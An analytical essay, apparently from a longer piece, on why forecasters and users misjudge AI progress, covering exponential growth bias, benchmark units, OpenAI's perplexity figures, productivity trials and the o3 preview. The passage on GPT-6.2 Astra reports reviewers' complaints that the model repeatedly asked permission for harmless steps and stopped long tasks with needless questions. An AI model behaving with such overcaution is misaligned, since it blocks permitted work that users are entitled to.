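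Writing down the reference classes in advance doesn't help if none of them contains anything like the new case. In the summer of 2024, the four leaders since GPT-4 had each gained between 0.7 and 1.2 points. Any reasonable forecast based on those steps would have been about one point for the next leader, but o1-mini gained 6.6. Lovallo and Kahneman concede in *Delusions of Success* (2003) that the outside view can miss unprecedented extreme outcomes, though they expect it to do better in most cases.

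A forecaster who knew in 2024 that OpenAI had a new training method had good inside information and should have used it. But people almost always think they have a reason why the next model will be different. One workable compromise is to start from the reference classes and adjust only for a specific reason, stating the reason and the size of the adjustment beforehand. Other people can then check whether such reasons usually improved the forecast.

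## How can people expect too much of the next model and too little of the next three years?

People who compare the next model with a famous leap are forecasting a single step. People tend to reason differently about forecasts several years ahead, which governments and investors often need. The same person can be disappointed by nearly every new model and still be astonished by three years of progress.

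### One forecaster, two errors

Suppose the best AI model has a time horizon of one hour, the horizon doubles every four months, and a new model appears every two months. Two months is half the doubling time, so each model's horizon should be √2, or about 1.4, times the previous model's. Someone who expects the next model to triple the horizon will be disappointed even though progress is exactly on trend, because tripling takes a little over six months, or about three releases.

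After a year the horizon has doubled three times, from one hour to eight. The same person sees that it grew by seven hours, expects it to grow by seven more in each of the next two years, and predicts 22 hours at the end of the third year. But if the doublings continue at the same rate, there will be nine in three years, and the horizon will reach 512 hours.

No single growth rate explains both mistakes. Someone who expected each of the 18 models released in three years to triple the horizon would have predicted a horizon of about 387 million (3¹⁸) hours. The forecaster in the example must have switched methods, multiplying by a large jump they remembered to predict the next model, but adding up past gains to predict three years ahead.

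Straight-line thinking alone can produce both errors only in a special case. Suppose someone knows at the start that the horizon will reach eight hours within a year, and expects it to grow by the same amount every month. They expect the first model to add 1.2 hours, but it adds only 0.4. After that year, the straight line underestimates even the next model, which adds 3.3 hours instead of 1.2. People who extend past gains in a straight line should therefore underestimate new models. If they are disappointed, something else has raised their expectations, such as anchoring on an earlier leap.

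### Exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate compounding growth. In experiments that Wagenaar and Sagaria published in 1975, participants saw the first few values of a growing quantity and predicted a later one by intuition. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar illustrate the task with an index that has values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 from 1971 to 1975. Each value is about 2.7 times the previous one, so the index should reach 22,026 in 1980. Ninety percent of Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants predicted less than half the correct value.

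A simple formula described the participants' errors well. If a quantity really grows by a factor of eᵇ each year, people predict as if it grew by

α × e^(β × b)

Here β is the share of the growth rate b that people take into account, and α is a constant that doesn't depend on the growth rate. For most participants, β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. With α equal to 1, the formula gives a predicted answer for the index above of about 403 for people who see numbers and about 181 for people who see a graph. Adding the last year's rise of 93 five times would give 613, so people can predict less growth than they would by assuming the latest yearly rise stays constant. But α varied a lot between participants, and a value of 1.1 would raise the answer of 403 to about 650.

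Showing people more of the series doesn't solve the problem, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. Inverting the series so that it falls instead of rising helps more. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students in Utrecht falling series, such as the land area per person in a growing population. The median participant took account of more than half of the growth rate, and the best quarter answered correctly. A falling series is easier because it has already covered most of the distance to the answer and can't go below zero. Someone following AI could try this by tracking the falling price of a fixed capability.

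The bias also seems to affect decisions about money. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, used American surveys in which people estimated the total they would repay on a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly instalments, and the interest rate this implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 might answer 20%. The true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower pays off part of the debt every month and so owes much less than $1,000 for most of the year. Households that made larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other differences between them. This correlation doesn't show that the bias caused the borrowing, but it suggests that people also make these errors outside laboratory puzzles.

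During the COVID-19 pandemic, psychologists could study the bias while people were watching exponential growth in the news. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, recruited Americans online in late March 2020, when infections in the United States were doubling about every three days. In their first study, participants estimated the number of cases on each of the previous five days. The estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 46%. This resembles the special case above, in which someone expects too much early on and too little later, but these participants were estimating past cases, not forecasting.

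In another study, Lammers and colleagues gave participants the current number of cases and the doubling time, and asked them to forecast the number 15 days later. Half answered straight away, and half first estimated the number at four intermediate dates, three days apart. The second group's final estimates were 2.7 times as high as the first group's. Both groups had the same information, so the people who answered directly had evidently failed to work out the effect of five doublings in a row.

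### Doubling times and logarithmic charts

The way someone states a growth rate also affects the forecasts that people make from it. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* describes a country with 974 infections and asks participants to say, without a calculator, how many there will be in 30 days. Some participants learn the daily growth rate and others the doubling time. *Intuition and exponential growth* reports these results for slow and fast growth:

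| | Told the daily growth rate | Told the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Slow growth | 9% | 8 days |
| Correct answer | about 13,000 | about 13,000 |
| Median answer | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Share of biased answers | 65% | 41% |
| Fast growth | 26% | 3 days |
| Correct answer | about 1 million | about 1 million |
| Median answer | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Share of biased answers | 90% | 67% |

The median answer for fast growth was too low by a factor of about four (two doublings out of ten) when people were given the doubling time, and by a factor of more than 60 when they were given the growth rate. People who follow METR's time horizons get the more helpful format, because METR publishes a doubling time. People who hear only that a new model can work on tasks two hours longer than the previous one could have little reason to think in doublings.

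Exponential growth looks nearly flat and then turns steeply upwards on a linear axis, where equal distances stand for equal amounts. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, it becomes a straight line, which should make it easier to extrapolate. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) found that 521 people continued linear trends precisely and with little bias, but consistently underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy.

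*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* compared linear and logarithmic axes by having 122 participants each judge 20 charts of an epidemic. They underestimated most when the axis was linear and the epidemic was already well advanced. With a logarithmic axis, their predictions came close to the correct value in some conditions. However, people more often misdescribe what logarithmic charts show. A reader can easily take a straight line on METR's chart to mean that AI gains the same number of hours every year.

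### Trend damping

Forecasters also tend to expect growth to slow. When people continue a rising series by eye, they usually end up below the trend line, and when they continue a falling one, they usually end up above it. This is called trend damping, and Harvey and Reimers (2013) compared three explanations for it in *Trend Damping*. People might anchor on the last value and adjust too little, drift towards the average of the series they saw earlier in the experiment, or expect new trends to behave like those they know from everyday life.

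In the first experiment, participants saw a company's invented sales figures for 50 periods and predicted the next eight, for each of 20 series. They predicted too little growth for most of the steeper curves and too much for curves that were already flattening. Anchoring can't explain the overestimates, because someone who adjusts too little from the last value would never overshoot. Participants also gave higher forecasts for the same curve if the other series they saw were steep. In the last experiment, each person saw only one series. Participants still predicted too little for steady and accelerating growth and slightly too much for flattening growth, so they must have had some idea of normal growth before they started.

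How much people underestimate exponential growth probably depends on their experience. Harvey and Reimers describe a 1983 study in which the psychologist Gideon Keren showed people in Canada and Israel four years of exponentially rising food prices and asked them to predict future prices. The Israelis, who had lived through much higher inflation, underestimated the rise far less. People who have followed AI closely for several years may likewise be used to faster growth.

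Experimenters count damping as an error because they generate the series themselves and let the trend continue. Timmers and Wagenaar told their participants to assume that nothing would stop it. Real trends often stop because growth uses up whatever it depends on. A population runs short of food, or a new technology runs out of new customers. Harvey and Reimers argue that damping is a sensible habit because most real growth flattens.

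Statistical forecasts support them. Gardner and McKenzie tested a damped trend on 1,001 real series in 1985 and found that it improved forecasts further into the future, and a later competition with 3,003 series confirmed the result. In its simplest form, the method is:

forecast for year n = current value + (φ + φ² + … + φⁿ) × last year's gain

The number φ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller φ makes growth fade sooner. For an exponential trend, a forecaster can apply the formula to the number of doublings. In the example above, the horizon doubled three times in the first year. With φ at 0.8, it would double 2.4 times in the second year and 1.9 times in the third, reaching about 160 hours. That is less than a third of the exponential forecast but about seven times the straight-line forecast of 22 hours.

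Damping and straight-line thinking both make distant forecasts too low if the trend continues, so it can be hard to tell which one a forecaster is using. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% success later than either measured trend implies. The median superforecaster's forecast for the end of 2026 implies a monthly gain in hours. If that gain stayed constant, the horizon would reach eight hours in the summer of 2028, the year the median superforecaster gave. The median expert's date, 2030, is later than even a straight line implies. These medians come from separate questions, and the forecasters may have had specific obstacles in mind, so they don't prove that anyone misunderstood exponential growth.

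### Amara's law

The worked example has the same structure as Amara's law, a well-known saying that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The law is named after Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, a research organisation in California. It's unclear when he first said it, and the idea is older than the name. In *Libraries of the Future* (1965), the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider already treated it as a familiar maxim that people expect too much of one year and too little of five or ten.

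No one seems to have tested the law systematically. A researcher would need forecasts for many technologies, written down in advance, with the same people predicting the same quantity for both a near and a distant date. Without such a record, people tend to illustrate the law with successes like the internet and rarely mention supersonic passenger jets, which disappointed in both the short and the long run.

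The law is also hard to refute, because the length of the short run is undefined. If a technology disappoints for twenty years, a believer can still say the long run hasn't begun. The evidence on AI only partly supports the law's claim about the short run. Many people hoped for too much from GPT-5, but forecasters who made numerical predictions a year ahead have mostly underestimated benchmark scores and revenue.

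### If the exponential trend ends

People who forecast slower AI progress than the trend implies may be right, even if they do it out of habit. AI companies have improved their models partly by spending much more on computing power each year, and no company's spending can grow faster than the economy forever. Chips, electricity and good training data could also become scarce. If progress depends on these inputs, it should slow when their growth slows, unless better methods make up the difference.

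Past data may give little warning. The standard model of growth with a limit is the logistic curve, which starts out almost exactly like an exponential and later levels off. Suppose that the time horizon in the example followed such a curve towards a limit of 100 hours:

| Time horizon in hours | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential trend | 8 | 64 | 512 |
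| Logistic curve with a limit of 100 hours | 7.5 | 39 | 84 |
| Damped forecast made after 1 year (φ = 0.8) | – | 42 | 160 |
| Straight-line forecast made after 1 year | – | 15 | 22 |

After a year, the exponential and logistic curves differ by half an hour, far less than the usual uncertainty about a model's time horizon. If progress then followed the logistic curve, the exponential forecast would be six times too high by the third year. The naive straight-line forecast would be about a quarter of the true value, which is closer in relative terms.

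The limit of 100 hours is arbitrary, and nobody knows whether AI has a comparable limit or how high it might be. An exponential trend can last much longer than seems natural. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for roughly half a century, and predictions that the growth would soon fade were wrong for decades. New methods can replace exhausted ones, as reasoning models did after OpenAI's disappointment with Orion. Measured doubling times in AI have so far become shorter, which is evidence against the view that the slowdown has already begun but weaker evidence about the next three years.

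The case for damping is therefore strongest for distant forecasts and weak for the next release. Over two months, the damped forecast hardly differs from the trend, and in both, the next model's horizon is roughly 1.4 times the last one's. Over two years, the two forecasts differ by a factor of three. Someone who can't tell whether the growth will last could use the damped forecast of 160 hours as a median, with a range wide enough to include both 84 and 512 hours.

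## Why can a large gain look small?

A new model's time horizon can be 1.4 times the last one's, as the trend predicts, without most users noticing a difference. Sometimes test scores are already too close to the maximum to show the gain, and sometimes users rarely ask for anything hard enough to reveal it. Some gains in test scores also bring no practical benefit, so users see little change.

### The same scores in three units

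GPT-3 correctly answered 44% of the questions on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and GPT-4 answered 86%. GPT-5 added only a few points. According to Obsolete, the *New Scientist* journalist Alex Wilkins cited these scores to support his claim that GPT-5 was a smaller step than GPT-4 on many benchmarks. But after GPT-4 only 14 points were left to gain, so GPT-5 could not have matched GPT-4's gain of 42 points.

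Analysts can also count errors or calculate odds, which are correct answers divided by wrong ones. The table compares the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to 93%, a score OpenAI's models had reached before GPT-5.

| | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to 93% |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 42 | 7 |
| Errors per 100 questions | 56 to 14 | 14 to 7 |
| Number of times the error rate halved | 2 | 1 |
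| Odds | 0.8 to 6.1 | 6.1 to 13.3 |
| Gain in odds | 7.8-fold | 2.2-fold |

The later step is a sixth the size of the earlier one in percentage points, half the size when measured in halvings of the error rate, and about three-eighths the size if equal ratios of odds count as equal steps. Wilkins had a point, since the later step is smaller by all three measures, but percentage points exaggerate the difference.

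On the programming test HumanEval, which step was larger depends on the unit. Wilkins gives scores of 0% for GPT-3, 67% for GPT-4 and 93.4% for GPT-5. The gain shrank from 67 percentage points to 26, but GPT-4's error rate was a third of GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was a fifth of GPT-4's.

The best unit for measuring a gain depends on how someone uses the model. If a person checks every answer, the benefit is proportional to the gain in percentage points, so going from 86% to 93% accuracy saves seven corrections per hundred answers. Someone who wants the model to complete ten steps in a row without a mistake benefits much more from the same gain. If errors are independent and the model never corrects itself, its chance of getting all ten steps right is its single-step accuracy raised to the tenth power, which here rises from 22% to 48%.

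The ceiling may also be below 100%, because answer keys can contain mistakes. If three questions in every hundred had a wrong key, a model that answered every question correctly would score 97%. Avoidable errors would then have fallen by more than half, from 11 to 4 per hundred questions.

However, a small rise is sometimes just a small gain. OpenAI published these scores when it released GPT-5.2. The odds are calculated from them:

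| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Gain in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 88.1% | 92.4% | 1.6-fold |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 50.8% | 55.6% | 1.2-fold |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 17.6% | 52.9% | 5.3-fold |

The gains on GPQA Diamond and SWE-Bench Pro are similar in percentage points, but the GPQA Diamond gain is clearly larger in odds. Saturation can't explain GPT-5.2's modest gain on SWE-Bench Pro, because there was still plenty of room to improve. It is a plausible explanation for a disappointing score only if earlier scores were already close to the maximum.

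### What more computing power buys

While developers train a language model, they follow a measure that has no fixed set of questions. The model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as developers use more computing power. In their simplest form,

loss = A × C^(−α)

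C is the computing power used in training, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate by training models of different sizes. The exponent α is small. If it is 0.05, ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, an 11% reduction. A hundredfold increase, roughly the step OpenAI used to take between whole-number versions of GPT, lowers the loss by 21%. Halving the loss would require 2²⁰ times as much computing power, or about a million times.

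Even a perfect model couldn't predict some things, such as a name that a programmer picked at random. The loss therefore has a floor above zero, and extra computing power reduces only the part above it. If half of a loss of 1.0 is unavoidable, a tenfold increase in computing power removes 11% of the other half, and the total falls only to about 0.95.

These percentages seem disappointing for such large investments because the loss is an average over single tokens. Small differences per token add up over a page of text.

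### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He wants AI companies to agree on limits to development, based partly on this measure, until they can better understand and monitor their models. He calls the measure log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

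Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was always certain and right would score 0, so lower scores are better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI kept out of training.

The last column of the table converts Pachocki's figures into the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the correct token, assuming the figures use natural logarithms.

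| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | at least 45% |
| The model that began to produce "groundbreaking" mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |

The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 astonished many users, but the typical probability given to each token rose by only three percentage points. Log-perplexity fell by 0.08 per token, which adds up to 8 over a passage of 100 tokens. GPT-4 therefore gave a typical 100-token passage about 3,000 (e⁸) times the probability that GPT-3.5 gave it.

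Pachocki associates each level of log-perplexity with new abilities, such as fluent conversation with GPT-3.5 and useful step-by-step reasoning with GPT-4. He expects more at about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know which ones. He stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level. So even if you knew exactly how far the next model's loss would fall, you couldn't predict how large the step would seem to users.

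Pachocki's graph also shows that a single measure can mislead. thezvi reads it as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Yet GPT-5 had already scored 24 points above GPT-4 on the ECI. thezvi adds that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar log-perplexities, although GPT-5.5 Pro scored almost 24 points above GPT-4.5 on the ECI.

Capabilities rose anyway because OpenAI improved its post-training and built reasoning models. Log-perplexity misses these gains because it measures only how well a model predicts each token of existing text. Pachocki writes that reasoning doesn't lower perplexity even though it makes models drastically more capable. Epoch AI's finding that models without reasoning improved by 6 ECI points a year, compared with 14 at the frontier, supports the same explanation.

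The graph then drops steeply in 2026. thezvi sees a huge improvement in pre-training between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Pachocki attributes the drop mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to AI's own contributions.

Some of the flat stretch may be an artefact of how software splits text into tokens. Log-perplexity is the average loss per token, so it depends on the number of tokens. Suppose a file has 100 tokens and a total loss of 100, giving a log-perplexity of 1.0. If new software splits the same file into 90 longer tokens and the total loss stays the same, the log-perplexity rises to 1.11, although the model predicts the file just as well. OpenAI changed its splitting method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the graph doesn't correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the graph's shape is an artefact. thezvi doubts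 this but concedes that OpenAI had little held-out text to test on.

Comparisons between companies are even harder, because each uses different training data and usually splits text into tokens in its own way. Microsoft could make a direct comparison only because it had OpenAI's test text and split it the same way. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested measuring loss per byte of text instead, which would remove the problem of different tokens.

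Pachocki also says that low perplexity isn't useful in itself and that nobody knows how low it can go. As models approach that limit, further falls will look smaller even if each corresponds to a larger gain in ability. Google DeepMind researchers object that a model with low perplexity isn't necessarily accurate, according to the news site PYMNTS. thezvi questions whether lower perplexity caused the breakthroughs in mathematics, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time.

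### Easy tasks and awkward models

Most users judge a new model by their own tasks, not by losses or odds, and the old model could already do many of those tasks. Suppose someone gives a chatbot 100 tasks a month, and the old model handles 90 well while the new one handles 94. The user gets four more good results, spread over the month. A benchmark containing only tasks like the ten the old model failed would show a rise from 0% to 40%.

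Few people would notice such a change without keeping records. Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between two models. If one answers 44% of questions correctly and the other 86%, fewer than 20 questions per model are enough. If they score 86% and 93%, the tester needs about 300 per model. Obsolete adds that many recent gains have been in mathematics and programming, where non-experts can't easily see them.

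A model can also become more capable but less pleasant to use. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and the scores that thezvi collected were excellent. It scored 41% on Ember-0, a robotics benchmark on which the previous best was 20%. It was also the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, though only with software that manages the model's context. It scored 70.3% with the standard software.

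Wright (2026) reports in *Anthropic Could Be the Real Winner in OpenAI’s Latest Model Release* that most of the early reviews were nevertheless harsh. The investor Matt Shumer called GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller sibling Sol "essentially unusable". He complained mainly that the model kept asking permission for harmless steps such as downloading a file. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, got a good simulation of a space elevator out of Astra but found it often frustrating and harder to steer than other models. On launch day, Willison quoted feedback that the reviewer Theo Browne had sent OpenAI before the release. Browne had asked for a new video game level, and after two hours the model stopped to ask him which of two internal video files one of its own subagents should use.

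Asking permission may even have raised one of Astra's scores. Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment part of GDPx, a benchmark of professional work, which was about four times the previous best. The testing firm SemiAnalysis attributed much of that gain to healthcare and insurance tasks, in which Astra asks before it acts and doesn't leak personal data. A hospital might pay for that caution, but Shumer found similar behaviour maddening.

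Thibault Sottiaux, who leads product work at OpenAI, replied that the reviewers had received the model "a while ago" and that his team had changed a lot in the three or four days before the release. Dan Shipper, whose company Every had tested the model, answered that Every had kept testing during those days and that OpenAI had never told them about any changes. One user quoted by thezvi partly supports Sottiaux, saying Astra was basically unusable for mathematics at first and became good after an update. Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with".

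Users with very hard problems were much happier. One said that Astra had finished a mathematics project he had worked on for two months with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. But at Every, nobody who tried Astra for their usual writing, design and coding switched to it. These comments come from people who chose to post them, so they can't show how many users benefited. They do suggest that the release was a large step for some people and a step backwards for others.

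### Judging a model from a few answers

People must also decide which tasks to give a model, and they usually decide after seeing only a few of its answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, show how this can make a better model look worse. In their framework, the success rate a user sees is

Σ (share of the user's questions that are x) × (1 if the model answers x correctly, otherwise 0)

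The sum runs over all questions x. A better model answers more of them correctly, but it may also change which questions the user asks.

They give the example of two models that can both do arithmetic. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is usually easier. A user who recognises the weaker model's limits will give it only arithmetic, and it will always be right. The same user may conclude that the stronger model can do all mathematics. If they then split their questions equally among the three subjects, it will be wrong a third of the time, even though it can answer everything the weaker model can and more.

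To see how people draw such conclusions, the researchers ran an online survey. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in MMLU and another benchmark, and the survey produced 18,972 such pairs of estimates. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that were likely to prompt a revision, and trained a small language model to predict when people would make one. It predicted a revision 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a correct one. If these predictions are right, one mistake affects a model's reputation more than one success does.

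Vafa and colleagues then compared the predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight language models. When wrong and correct answers carried equal weight, people's beliefs fitted GPT-4 best. When a wrong answer carried 99 times the weight of a correct one, they fitted GPT-4 worst, because people were too confident in it. Scores in the second case differed little, ranging from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca, a far weaker model.

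The study offers a plausible reason why users might run into more failures after an upgrade. They may try harder things with a more impressive model. But the study doesn't show that people reject better models in daily use. Its participants judged a model from a single answer to an exam-style question, and people may have learned more about AI's strengths since 2024.

### Hidden gains and absent gains

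Most of these gains so far were real but hard to see. When scores are already near the maximum or the tasks are too easy, a test can hide an improvement that a harder one would reveal. But a model can also score higher without helping anyone work faster. No benchmark can rule that out, so researchers have to measure the work itself.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, did this for METR with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used a code editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows the results for a task that would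 take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | 76 |
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Measured result | 119 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 |

The programmers were slower with AI but still believed it had made them faster. Each did a given task only once, either with AI or without, so they couldn't compare the two directly. User impressions can therefore be too favourable as well as too harsh.

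The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain. The setting was also hard for AI, because the programmers knew their projects extremely well and the projects had strict quality standards. Becker and colleagues warn that AI may still be useful in many other settings. The trial compared AI with no AI, so it measured the total effect of the tools available in early 2025, not the step from one model to the next.

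METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning group and from 15% less to 9% more for the new one.

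METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. Others refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR thinks programmers probably benefited more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

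The first trial gives reason not to rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, because METR's programmers misjudged even whether AI made them faster or slower. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees who use the company's best internal model consider themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it may be unreliable too. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before doesn't refute it, because that finding measures model improvement rather than employee productivity.

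Giving everyone the same task prevents people from holding back tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or Anthropic's newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This task is easy to score, however, and the time saved could be much smaller on work whose quality is harder to measure.

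## Why do early demonstrations promise more than the released model delivers?

AI companies sometimes publish a model's test scores months before customers can use it. People base their expectations on those scores, but the company may still change the model or decide to run it more cheaply. OpenAI's o3 is a well-documented example, because outsiders tested the released model on two of the benchmarks that had drawn attention to the preview.

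### The December preview

OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024 in a livestream called "Early evals for OpenAI o3". In *Live blog*, Willison (2024) guessed from the title that he wouldn't get a new model to try. He was right, since OpenAI offered early access only to safety researchers. Altman said the full model would follow shortly after the end of January, but it came out on 16 April 2025.

The most striking result was on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles. In each puzzle, a system sees a few examples of inputs and outputs and has to work out the rule. OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o1, had reached 32%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested the o3 preview on 100 unpublished tasks. The preview scored 75.7% with six samples (separately generated answers) per task and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took 172 times as much computing power.

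ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called o3's score a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". The same post said that o3 wasn't AGI, still failed some very easy tasks, and might score under 30% on the next version of the benchmark, but readers who remembered only the headline number missed those warnings.

### The model people could use

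ARC Prize published its first results for the released model in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), six days after the launch. It added the high setting in a later test.

| Model | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|
| o1, high setting | 32% |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% |
| o3 preview, 6 samples | 75.7% |
| Released o3, low setting | 41% |
| Released o3, medium setting | 53% |
| Released o3, high setting | 60.8% |

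Even the cheaper preview scored 44 points above o1. The released model scored at most 29 points above o1, about two-thirds of that gain. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it scored below 3% at both the low and medium settings.

At the high setting, the model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks in April before failing or timing out, and got 82% of those 37 right. Quoting that score as evidence that the release had matched the preview would have been misleading, because the easier tasks tended to finish first. ARC Prize kept it off the leaderboard for this reason.

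OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released model was different from the one it had previewed. The released model could also process images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. Customers couldn't buy as much computing power per question as OpenAI had used in December. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks, but hadn't trained the released model on them directly. Developers are allowed to train on those tasks, but ARC Prize never tested a version without that training and can't say how much it helped.

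The most obvious explanation is the released model's lower computing budget, but its importance is hard to measure. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* put the cost per task at $200 for the six-sample preview and $0.50 for the released model on high. ARC Prize has since cut its estimate for the preview to $26 by assuming a lower price per token. For the 1,024-sample run, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives $20,000 per task, while ARC Prize's revised figure is $4,560. Nobody could buy the preview, so estimates of its costs rest on assumed prices.

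Changes to the model itself probably contributed to the gap too. OpenAI designed o3-pro, a version of the released model, to think for longer. It scored 59.3%, slightly lower than ordinary o3 on high, despite costing about eight times as much per task. This suggests that more computing power would not have closed the whole gap, although o3-pro still used less than the preview.

A buyer might reasonably have preferred the released model. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task to solve the same puzzles, which was less than the preview's cost on any of these estimates but ten times the released model's. ARC Prize calls accuracy scores reported without cost "marketing, not science," because developers can "buy" extra accuracy, and argues that they should always report both.

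### FrontierMath

OpenAI also announced in December that o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, of which other models had solved about 2%. Epoch AI tested the released model two days after its launch and found that it solved about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

OpenAI had given two scores in December, one of at most 10% and the other of at least 25%, according to Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician. BusinessGhana reports that OpenAI's Mark Chen had said the higher score required aggressive computing settings. Epoch AI's result agrees with the lower score, which few people remembered. Glazer says Epoch AI doesn't know exactly how OpenAI got the higher score, but is fairly sure that the public had no way to get that performance out of the model.

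Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for the difference. OpenAI may have used more computing power or better supporting software, and it tested o3 on 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. The different problem sets probably can't explain the whole difference. A score of 25% on 180 problems means o3 solved 45. If the larger set included all 45, o3 would have scored about 16% on it without solving any others.

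Extra attempts can raise a model's score a lot. In Epoch AI's tests on FrontierMath, GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run, but 46% when a problem counted as solved if any of 32 runs succeeded. A user who ran the model 32 times wouldn't get the full benefit, because they would still have to work out which answer was right.

OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, and some critics suspected it of training o3 on the answers. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI owned the 300 problems and had the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known this. Fortune (2025) described the affair as "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". Epoch AI was at fault for telling contributors too little, but the conflict of interest doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. Epoch AI's test of the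 model also supported the lower of OpenAI's two scores.

Both o3 scores come from a flawed version of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. All scores rose after the update, so o3 might well have done better on a corrected set in both December and April.

On other benchmarks, the released model came close to the preview. According to Beebom, it scored 83.3% on GPQA Diamond's science questions, compared with 87.7% in December. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 69.1%, compared with 71.7%. The large drops came on the two benchmarks where OpenAI is known to have used exceptional amounts of computing power for the preview.

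The demonstration was also a fairly good guide to what would soon be possible. GPT-5 came out less than eight months later and beat the announced 25% in a single run on Epoch AI's own software. People who treated the December score as a forecast for late 2025 were more accurate than those who expected the next product to match it.

### The optimizer's curse

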